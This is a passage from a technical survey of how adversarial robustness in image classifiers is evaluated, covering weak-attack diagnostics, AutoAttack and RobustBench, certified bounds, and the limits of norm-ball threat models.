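In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) distinguished the true worst-case risk from the risk researchers measure with a particular attack. They warned that a defense may lower the measured risk without lowering the true risk. Using gradient-free attacks, they reduced the accuracy of several then-recent defenses to near zero.

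The same reasoning gives several ways to detect a weak attack:

| Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|
| A multi-step attack causes at least as many errors as a one-step attack | The multi-step attack is getting stuck |
| More steps and random restarts eventually make little difference | The attack was stopping too early or depended on a lucky start |
| White-box attacks cause more errors than transferred or other black-box attacks | The network's gradients are misleading |
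| The loss and the number of errors rise with ε, and a large enough ε defeats the network | The attack is missing examples that it is allowed to use |
| Random sampling finds no adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none | The gradient attack is missing examples nearby |

Thermometer encoding had failed one of these checks in its designers' own tests. The white-box attack left its accuracy at 80%, but examples transferred from an adversarially trained network lowered it further, to 67%.

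These checks can expose a weak attack, but passing them all doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned that their list of warning signs might not cover every case, yet later papers used it as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise inside a network. Its designers had reported none of the five warning signs.

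Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, using ε = 4/255. Under ordinary 10-step PGD, one version of the noise raised accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. They recommend adding this averaging to the checks, but say the checks may still miss some cases.

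### Guidelines and adaptive attacks

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues turned much of this experience into a checklist. They ask researchers to give attacks access to the complete defense, to use several kinds of attack, and to report clean accuracy and all the attack settings. The most important requirement is an adaptive attack, which uses knowledge of how the defense works. If the designers then change the defense, they need to adapt the attack to the new version.

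Researchers began to answer the checklist item by item in their papers. For example, an appendix to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), added after the guidelines appeared, lists an attack designed for the paper's defense. It also counts the Carlini–Wagner attack as adaptive, although that attack wasn't designed for this defense. A completed checklist shows which tests researchers ran, but readers still have to judge whether the attacks were strong enough.

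In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed that evaluations often fell short of this standard. They defeated thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. The team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need careful tuning to the particular defense.

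### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The need for expert attention made results hard to compare across dozens of papers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, noted that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get misleading results. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

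- A version of PGD that maximizes cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size.
- The same method with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that uses random search.

An image counts as a success for the defense only if all four attacks fail on it.

The new version of PGD begins with a step size of 2ε. At set points during the attack, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point found so far. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size levelled off after a few iterations, so a large number of steps doesn't guarantee a strong attack.

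The second loss in AutoAttack solves the problem that defensive distillation had exposed. In its basic form it is

−(logit of the true label − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the logits are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first belongs to the true label, the loss is −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, but the gradient of the cross-entropy would round to zero. The loss is positive only if the network gives a wrong label.

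Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one, where the difference was only 0.03 percentage points. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for eight. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%.

The different attacks were essential to the evaluation. On another CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.5% under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under the attack with the new loss.

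The accuracy under attack of the networks that Mądry and colleagues released in 2017 fell much less. AutoAttack reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.04%, three points lower than the organizers' first white-box attack had, and less than one point lower than the best attack of 2018 had. It reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.50%, about one point lower than the organizers' attack had. Several newer defenses with higher reported scores turned out to be less robust than the 2017 network.

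Croce and Hein described AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, which is compatible with the view that a full evaluation also needs adaptive attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) combined the two in a leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also shows the lowest accuracy that any other attack has produced.

The RobustBench leaderboard excludes networks that have generally zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimization procedure on each input. These rules closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients and exclude defenses that a standard set of attacks can't test reliably. Some of the excluded defenses may be robust, so the leaderboard covers only part of the field.

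The leaderboard also flags suspicious results. AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the white-box gradient attacks, because this suggests misleading gradients. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing a network with a reported accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and running Square Attack 30 times from random starts reduced it to 7.4%.

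Having many networks to test also helps the designers of attacks. They had often tested their attacks only on the 2017 networks and those trained with TRADES, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had become too specialized for these few.

### Current scores and disputes

In early 2021, the highest score on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was 66.56%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.71% under AutoAttack, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists that network first on the leaderboard. Its score is almost 30 points above the 2017 network's 44.04%, but an attacker can still cause an error on more than a quarter of the test images. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the leaderboard's 98 networks in this category all date from 2018 to 2024.

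*MeanSparse* (2024) modifies a network after adversarial training by blocking small deviations of its internal values from their average. This could also remove gradients that attacks use, so defenses of this kind especially need to be tested with an adaptive attack as well as AutoAttack.

Even papers that use AutoAttack don't always run the same test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB as ineffective on the networks it tests, and uses a fixed quarter of the test images, or 2,500. Its scores are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. Chance could easily cause a difference that large in a sample of this size, so small gaps between such results mean little.

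Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to ranking defenses at a single perturbation budget ε. They tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks at a range of ℓ2 budgets and found that 17 moved at least five places in the ranking. They also criticize AutoAttack for not showing how far its result is from the true worst case, and for not letting users choose how much computation to use.

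Their alternative uses attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, which gives a network's accuracy at every ε. They rank defenses by the area under the curve of accuracy against ε. They judge each set of attacks by comparing its results with the best results from a larger pool. This comparison can't reveal adversarial examples that every attack in the pool misses. The pool also contains only white-box gradient attacks, so it can't reliably test defenses with obfuscated gradients.

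The new attacks didn't undermine AutoAttack's scores at the standard ℓ∞ budgets. Scionis and colleagues tested their attack on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks that they had not used to design it. It matched or beat AutoAttack on only five, and the networks were on average 0.2 points more accurate under it than under AutoAttack. Under ℓ2, it matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13.

Researchers also disagree about whether a perfect score is possible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports that people also misclassified many of the altered images that fooled its best network. If the perturbation makes an image unrecognizable, the original label may no longer be a fair standard. The paper therefore proposes attacks that account for whether the altered image is still valid.

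*Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against machine-learning systems, takes a more pessimistic view of the field as a whole, arguing that progress has been slow even on small image perturbations, partly because researchers often test defenses poorly. It predicts that large language models will be harder to evaluate because they have no single well-defined task to secure.

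## Does approximately solving the min-max problem guarantee robustness?

The guarantee that Mądry and colleagues described in 2017 combines two claims. The first, that a small enough worst-case loss rules out every allowed attack, is true by definition. The second, that PGD comes close enough to the worst case to train and test robust networks, rests on experiments and on their conjecture that no first-order attack does much better.

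Even an exact solution of the min-max problem might not give a robust network. Mądry and colleagues note that the minimum has to be small, and a network that is too simple can have a high worst-case loss even with its best parameters. But training doesn't have to find the best parameters, because any with a provably small worst-case loss will do. A guarantee therefore depends on how well someone can measure the inner maximum.

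### A maximum that PGD misses

The worst-case loss lies between what PGD finds and what a proof can rule out:

loss found by PGD ≤ worst-case loss ≤ any proven upper bound

Consider a classifier with two labels and an attacker who can change one pixel by δ, measured in units of ε, so that δ lies between −1 and 1. Let f be the wrong label's score minus the true label's score, so the classifier makes an error when f is positive. Suppose

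f(δ) = −1 − 0.5δ + 10 × ReLU(δ − 0.8)

For the clean image, f is −1. When δ is below 0.8, the ReLU outputs zero and f rises as δ falls, so PGD with small steps moves to δ = −1, where f is −0.5 and the prediction is still correct. When δ is above 0.8, f rises steeply with δ and reaches 0.5 at δ = 1, where the prediction is wrong.

A uniformly random start lands above 0.8 only 10% of the time. From any other start, PGD finds a maximum cross-entropy loss of 0.47, but the true maximum is 0.97. Twenty independent starts all miss the error 12% of the time. If PGD could reach the error only when ten pixels all started in such a range, a random start would find it about once in ten billion tries.

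This weakness affects training as well as testing. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) warn in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that minimizing a lower bound can favor parameters for which the bound is far below the true worst-case loss. Suppose one set of parameters has a worst-case loss of 1.0, of which PGD finds 0.9, and another has a worst-case loss of 3.0, of which PGD finds only 0.5. PGD training favors the second set. One-step training fails in the same way when it reaches a degenerate minimum. Minimizing an upper bound is safer because a loose upper bound overestimates the worst-case loss.

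### Why exact answers are hard to compute

The one-pixel example is easy to solve exactly because its ReLU is either off or on. When the ReLU is off, f is −1 − 0.5δ and its highest value is −0.5. When the ReLU is on, f is 9.5δ − 9 and its highest value is 0.5, so the true maximum is 0.5. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of off and on. Each combination is a simple linear problem, but with 50 ReLUs there can be about a quadrillion of them.

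Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether any input within given linear limits can produce an output within given linear limits is NP-complete. An efficient method that works for every network is therefore unlikely to exist. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all.

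In the proof, each network input stands for one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The value for each clause equals 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values, and the total reaches the number of clauses only if every clause is satisfied. A fast method for checking every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

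Approximate answers can also be hard to compute. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows this for the size of the smallest ℓ1 perturbation that fools a network with n neurons. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always estimate that size to within a factor of about ln n.

These results concern the hardest cases, and many real networks are easier. The Reluplex program considers both states of a ReLU only when it has to. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, whereas earlier tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Image classifiers were still hard to verify. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) applied Reluplex to just ten MNIST images on two small networks, and some of the searches ran out of time.

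### Bounding the maximum from above

An upper bound on the worst-case loss can prove robustness even when the exact maximum is unknown. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) replaced each ReLU with looser linear constraints. They computed lower and upper bounds on the ReLU's input while the image stays in the norm ball, then allowed any output between the ReLU curve and the straight line joining the curve's points at those two bounds.

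In the one-pixel example, the ReLU's input ranges from −1.8 to 0.2, and the straight line is 0.1(δ + 1). Replacing the ReLU with this line gives f ≤ 0.5δ, so f can't exceed 0.5, which is also its exact maximum here.

The bound is usually looser when several ReLUs interact. Suppose

f(δ) = −0.3 + ReLU(δ) − ReLU(δ)

The two ReLUs always cancel, so f is always −0.3 and the classifier is never wrong. But the linear rule bounds each ReLU separately. At δ = 0 it allows each output to be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the upper bound on f is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, and the proof fails even though no adversarial example exists.

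The relaxed problem is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably, but solving one for every image and every wrong label would take too long. Wong and Kolter instead used its dual, a companion problem in which every valid solution gives a correct bound. They computed one such solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified version of the network, and trained the network to lower the resulting bound on the loss.

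On MNIST with ε = 0.1, their convolutional network had an error of 1.80% on clean images and 4.11% under PGD, and they proved that no attack within ε could raise its error above 5.82%. For a network with ordinary training, PGD raised the error to 81.68%, and the proven limit was 100%, which guarantees nothing. Their training took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. The method also needs a pass through the network for every number in the input, which made it infeasible for ImageNet.

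Raghunathan and colleagues developed a different bound for networks with one hidden layer. FGSM estimates the effect of an attack from the gradient at the original image. They instead bound the gradient over the whole norm ball:

f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + ε × (largest value of ‖∇f‖₁ anywhere in the ball)

That largest value is hard to compute, so they let the slope of each ReLU vary freely between 0 and 1 and relax the resulting problem into a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix. Their MNIST network had 4.2% clean error and a proven limit of 35% on its error under attack at ε = 0.1.

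Much of the difference between 35% and 5.82% comes from the networks. Wong and Kolter also trained a network of Raghunathan and colleagues' design, with one hidden layer of 500 units, and the two groups compared both bounds on both networks:

| Trained to lower | Error under PGD | Semidefinite limit | Linear limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| The linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

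Each bound was informative only for the network trained to lower it. A PGD-trained network of the same design had an error of only 11% under PGD, but the semidefinite bound on its error was far higher, so the method could prove little about its robustness. Later in 2018, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang) reported a tighter relaxation that gave meaningful guarantees for three networks that were not trained to lower its bound.

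### Making the inner problem concave

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, changed the attacker's problem to make it easier to solve. Instead of a fixed budget, the attacker pays a price γ for the squared size of the perturbation:

max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) − γ‖δ‖₂²

Suppose the slope of the loss changes by at most 3 per unit of distance. The slope of the penalty changes by 2γ per unit in the opposite direction. With γ = 2, that is 4, which is more than 3, so the whole expression is concave and has a single peak that gradient ascent can find. With γ = 1, it is only 2, so the loss can outweigh the penalty and false peaks can appear.

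The guarantee covers shifts in the distribution of the data. The attacker may move some images further than others, as long as the average squared distance is at most ρ. The average loss on a given set of images then can't exceed

γρ + the average of the penalized maximum

This bound also covers an attacker who moves every image by an ℓ2 distance of at most √ρ. But it limits the average loss, not the number of errors, so it can't be compared with the 5.82% or 35% figures.

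Sinha and colleagues' method penalizes the attacker's perturbations heavily enough to keep them small, so it guarantees only small to moderate robustness. The loss also has to be smooth, which rules out ReLUs, so they used a smooth alternative. On MNIST, the attacker's penalized problem was concave for 98% of the training images. The method matched or outperformed PGD training against imperceptible perturbations but did worse against large ones, and they describe it as a heuristic like the others when perturbations are large. A guarantee for future images needs an extra statistical term, which they say may be too large for practical use where security is critical.

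### Checking both bounds against exact answers

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, calculated the exact robust accuracy of several MNIST networks. They gave each ReLU a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on, then fixed the variables of ReLUs that can't change state anywhere in the norm ball. A solver searched the remaining combinations, ruling out many at a time.

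In Wong and Kolter's network, on average only 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs could change state, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. In a PGD-trained network of the same design, 546 could change state, and the solver took 136 seconds per image. The table gives error rates at ε = 0.1, shown as a range where the solver reached its 20-minute limit on some images.

| Network and training | Clean | Under PGD | Exact | Earlier proven limit |
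|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, Wong and Kolter's method | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Convolutional, PGD | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% to 7.21% | – |
| Two hidden layers, PGD | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% |
| One hidden layer, Raghunathan and colleagues' method | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% to 30.81% | 34.77% |

For Wong and Kolter's network, PGD missed errors on only 27 of 10,000 test images, so PGD's estimate was closer to the true error than the proven upper bound was. The two convolutional networks did almost equally well under PGD, and the PGD-trained one made about half as many errors on clean images. Its true error could be as high as 7.21%, but this reflects how hard the network is to verify and isn't evidence that it is less robust.

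PGD became less reliable as ε grew. Tjeng and colleagues also trained networks with Wong and Kolter's method for ε = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and PGD underestimated the networks' errors by 1.1, 3.1 and 9.8 percentage points. At ε = 0.4, it found 39.22% error when the exact figure was 48.98%. More random starts would probably have narrowed these gaps.

The errors PGD missed were mostly on images whose nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the norm ball. In the one-pixel example, the classifier also fails only near the edge, when the attacker uses at least 95% of the budget. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have many adversarial examples just inside the edge, so that it looks robust when tested with PGD but isn't.

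At the perturbation sizes used in 2017, PGD training gave much better measured results than certified training. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the better of two certified networks had a true error of about 24%. Mądry and colleagues' larger network had an error of 10.7% under their strongest attack and 12.0% under the best attack later submitted to their public challenge. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a certified network had a true robust accuracy of between 22.4% and 22.7%, about half the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured for theirs. However, a better attack could still show that the PGD-trained networks are less robust than measured, while the certified networks' figures hold against any attack within these perturbation sizes.

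### What "saddle point" does and doesn't mean

The name "saddle-point problem" is loose, because adversarial training doesn't need a saddle point, where neither attacker nor defender can gain by changing its choice alone. Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* that such a point always exists if the loss is convex in the defender's choice and concave in the attacker's. Otherwise, there may be no such point even if each side considers only small changes, and finding one is NP-hard in general.

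One of their examples is the loss −θ² + δ² + 4θδ, with θ between −1 and 1 and δ between −2 and 2. It has no saddle point, but training can still get stuck. Both slopes are zero at θ = δ = 0, so gradient steps that start there leave θ and δ unchanged. The loss there is 0, although the attacker could raise it to 4 by choosing δ = 2 or δ = −2.

If the attacker had to commit to the perturbations before the defender trained the network, the result would be the max-min value. This is never higher than the min-max value, so it may understate the threat from an attacker who sees the trained network. Mądry and colleagues don't show that the two values are equal for neural networks, but their argument for robustness doesn't depend on it.

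### Certified and measured robustness in 2026

Certified training has improved greatly on MNIST and much less on CIFAR-10. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports these accuracies for its own method under ℓ∞ limits:

| Dataset and ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
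| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% |

On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the proven upper bound on the error has fallen from Wong and Kolter's 5.82% to 1.47%. With ε = 0.3, certified accuracy is 93.98%, higher than the 88.00% that the 2017 PGD-trained network kept under the best attack submitted to the challenge.

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the certified accuracy of 35.84% is still below the 2017 network's 44.04% under AutoAttack, and less than half of the leaderboard's best score of 73.71%. Loose bounds can't explain the whole gap to the leaderboard, because the certified network classifies only 53.69% of clean images correctly. It would be 20 points behind even if all its correct predictions were certified.

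Progress at this budget is also slow. Interval bound propagation, an older and simpler method that tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, reaches 35.28% certified accuracy in the same comparison. The new method improves on that by only 0.56 points, although it raises clean accuracy by 5.2 points.

Some certificates now extend to ImageNet. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) uses random noise to certify predictions, and reports certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5. These radii can't be ℓ∞ budgets for pixels between 0 and 1, because an attacker could then turn any image uniformly gray. The results therefore can't be compared with those for ε = 8/255.

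## Why is robustness stated inside a norm ball, and what does that leave out?

Researchers adopted norm balls, the sets of images within a fixed distance of an original, largely because they make robustness easy to define and compute. Certificates and leaderboard scores cover only the images inside the ball. A network that resists every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.3 may still fail when an attacker changes one pixel by 0.4 or shifts the whole image sideways. From 2017 on, experiments showed that robustness inside one ball often doesn't extend to other changes.

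### How the convention arose

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation under ℓ2 instead of setting a limit on its length. They reported its root-mean-square size per pixel, which can be converted to ℓ2 length by multiplying by the square root of the number of pixels. For MNIST that factor is 28, so the average of 0.058 for their smallest network with hidden layers corresponds to a length of about 1.6. On AlexNet, an ImageNet network, the average was 0.0065, or less than two brightness levels per pixel.

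In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues justified ε, their limit on the change to each pixel, by the precision of digital images, but this supports an ε of only about 1/255. Their MNIST experiments used 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels. A footnote defends the larger value with a reason that doesn't apply to colour photographs. Each MNIST pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate variation within a range 0.5 wide.

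In 2015, Shaham and colleagues compared training under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and wrote that the set of allowed perturbations could be chosen to suit the problem.

Mądry and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the set of allowed perturbations should capture which images look alike to people. They used the ℓ∞ ball because others had studied it as a natural choice, and they called more comprehensive measures of similarity an important direction for future research. They set ε at 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, without deriving either number from human perception or sensor precision. Their public challenges used the same limits, which helped make these values standard.

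The MNIST value of ε, 0.3, is close to the largest at which Madry et al.'s training method works. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, repeated the training with ε from 0.1 to 1. At 0.3, the network was 98.2% accurate on clean digits and 91.1% accurate under PGD. At 0.4, both figures were 11.35%, which is the share of 1s among the test digits, so the network had probably learned to answer "1" every time.

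At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same gray, so no classifier could do much better than chance. At 0.4, a black pixel can rise only from 0 to 0.4 and a white one can fall only from 1 to 0.6, so rounding would still separate them. The failure at 0.4 is therefore due more to the training method than to the task.

### What a norm ball makes possible

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, point out that a precise definition of visual similarity would require a formal account of human perception. Images that are close enough under a norm do look alike, but a norm ball covers only part of what people would call similar, because images can also look alike when they are far apart under the norm.

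Stating robustness inside a norm ball makes claims about it easy to check. Anyone can subtract one image from another and confirm that no pixel differs by more than 8/255, so contest organizers can check 10,000 submitted images automatically. Groups that use the same norm and ε can compare their results. Many certificates also depend on the ball. Wong and Kolter's bounds, for example, start from the set of values that the pixels can take within it.

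Attacks become cheap too, because the best small step has a simple formula. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the attacker wants the perturbation δ of size ε that makes g · δ as large as possible:

- **ℓ∞:** The best step is the FGSM perturbation, δ = ε sign(g).
- **ℓ2:** The product g · δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when δ points along g, so δ = εg / ‖g‖₂.
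- **ℓ1:** The absolute changes add up to at most ε, so g · δ can't exceed ε times the steepest slope. The attacker reaches this maximum by spending the whole budget on the pixel with that slope.

After each step, PGD brings the perturbation back into the ball if it has left. Under ℓ∞ it clips each pixel's change to between −ε and ε, and under ℓ2 it shortens the whole perturbation to length ε. Under ℓ1 it reduces the size of every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the sizes sum to ε. With ε = 0.6, (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.4, −0.2, 0).

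The ℓ1 step is inefficient in a multi-step attack because it changes only one pixel at a time. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) introduced an attack that changes all the pixels with the steepest loss gradients together. Changing the top 1%, for example, alters about eight pixels of an MNIST digit per step. The attack also skips pixels that are already at 0 or 1 and can't move further in the direction that increases the loss.

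### How much the balls differ

At a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, each of the n numbers in the image changes by ε, so the ℓ2 length of the change is √(nε²) = ε√n. For MNIST at ε = 0.3 this is 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, and for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 it is about 1.74. The table compares these corners with changes to only a few pixels.

| Change to the image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, every pixel by 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 235 |
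| MNIST, 12 pixels from black to white | 1 | 3.5 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, every number by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10, one number from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Around an MNIST digit, the ℓ2 ball of radius 1.5 and the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 each contain changes that the other excludes. Every corner of the ℓ∞ ball lies outside the ℓ2 ball. Turning two black pixels white is a change of ℓ2 length 1.4, so it lies inside the ℓ2 ball but outside the ℓ∞ ball. Robustness throughout the ℓ∞ ball therefore guarantees robustness to ℓ2 changes only up to a length of 0.3. Only experiments can show whether a model is also robust to longer ones.

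### Small changes under other norms

Sharma and Chen attacked the MNIST challenge network without its ℓ∞ limit, which they considered unrealistic. They made adversarial examples on three ordinarily trained networks by solving

minimize c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

Here f is the Carlini–Wagner loss and β sets how strongly the attack favours changing few pixels. They then tested the examples on the PGD-trained network, which misclassified 39.9% of them at the lowest confidence setting and 99.8% at the highest. With β = 0, which removes the ℓ1 term, it misclassified only 4.9% at the lowest setting.

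At the lowest setting, the successful perturbations had an average ℓ1 size of 19, less than a tenth of what the challenge allowed, but their largest change to a single pixel averaged 0.8. The higher success rates required larger perturbations, with an average ℓ2 length of up to 7.7. Sharma and Chen judged the visual distortion from sample images made at the lowest setting, so the 39.9% success rate is better evidence of a weakness to faint changes than the 99.8% rate.

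Mądry and colleagues also tested their network outside the ℓ∞ ball used in training. It kept good accuracy under PGD even when the perturbation's ℓ2 length could reach 4.5. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that this test had been too weak. With the ℓ2 length limited to 1.5, the network was 88% accurate under a multi-step gradient attack but only 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses predicted labels and no gradients.

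The table shows accuracy under the strongest combination of attacks that Schott and colleagues ran. The attacks in the last column are limited in how many pixels they change, not in how much they change each one.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 1.5 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary, with rounded pixels | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| PGD-trained | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
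| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, with rounded pixels | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

PGD training gave the network some robustness under ℓ2 but made it less robust than an ordinary network when an attacker could change 12 pixels freely. Rounding protected a network much less than one would expect from Tramèr and colleagues' figure of at least 88.6%. The networks differed, but the earlier attack was probably also too weak.

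Schott and colleagues' own method, analysis by synthesis, learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and chooses the digit whose model best reproduces the image. They acknowledge that the method may have an unfair advantage because it doesn't provide ordinary gradients, although they designed an attack specifically for it. It reached only 54% clean accuracy in an early test on CIFAR-10.

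The choice of ε also affects the comparison. The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell from 88% at ε = 0.3 to 50% at 0.34, just beyond the limit used in its training. The rounded version of Schott and colleagues' method didn't fall to 50% until 0.44, so a limit of 0.35 would have reversed their ranking.

Tramèr and Boneh explain why gradient attacks had missed the weakness. The PGD-trained network's threshold filters stop an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 from using black pixels. An ℓ2 attacker can push a black pixel past the threshold, but the filter's output is flat below that threshold, so the gradient doesn't show that a larger change would help. The network therefore masks its gradients against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, even though ℓ∞ PGD works normally on it.

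Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, got past this masking by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. A network trained on ℓ∞ examples was 92.8% accurate under ordinary ℓ2 PGD but 0.0% under their attack. However, they allowed perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4, and Mądry and colleagues had found that some perturbations of that length could mislead people too, so Schott and colleagues' result at 1.5 is better evidence. Li and colleagues didn't see a similar collapse on CIFAR-10.

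### Rotations and translations

Engstrom and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, studied image changes that fall outside any small norm ball. They rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width, or three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. An attacker chooses only the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift, so the researchers could try a grid of 775 combinations on every image. The table gives accuracy under the worst combination.

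| Network | Clean | Rotation only | Shift only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 70.98% | 89.80% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, trained on ℓ∞ examples | 98.65% | 72.03% | 34.13% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 24.71% | 66.17% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ examples | 80.21% | 20.98% | 59.02% | 6.02% |

On MNIST, ℓ∞ training made the network much more vulnerable to shifts but barely changed its vulnerability to rotations. On CIFAR-10, neither the standard network nor the ℓ∞-trained one resisted an attack that combined shifts and rotations.

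Gradient attacks also worked poorly for finding harmful rotations and shifts. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 steps of gradient ascent on the angle and the shift left accuracy at 62.69%, while trying ten random combinations lowered it to 20.13%. The loss had many low local maxima where gradient ascent got stuck. The evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case therefore applies to pixel changes in a norm ball and can't be assumed to apply to other sets.

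The min-max objective still works when the perturbations are rotations and shifts. For each training image, Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random transformations and trained on the one with the highest loss, which made training about six times slower. This raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the grid attack to 69.17%, compared with 58.90% for training on one random transformation per image. On ImageNet, the corresponding accuracies were 52.76% with the worst of ten transformations, 32.90% with one random transformation, and 31.42% with ordinary training.

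### Training for several kinds of change at once

Tramèr and Boneh proved that a network that resists one kind of perturbation can't always learn to resist others too. They used an artificial problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One feature, x₀, usually equals y. Each of the other d features is noisy, with a standard deviation of 1 and a small average of ηy, where η shrinks as d grows. Together, these d features still predict y well.

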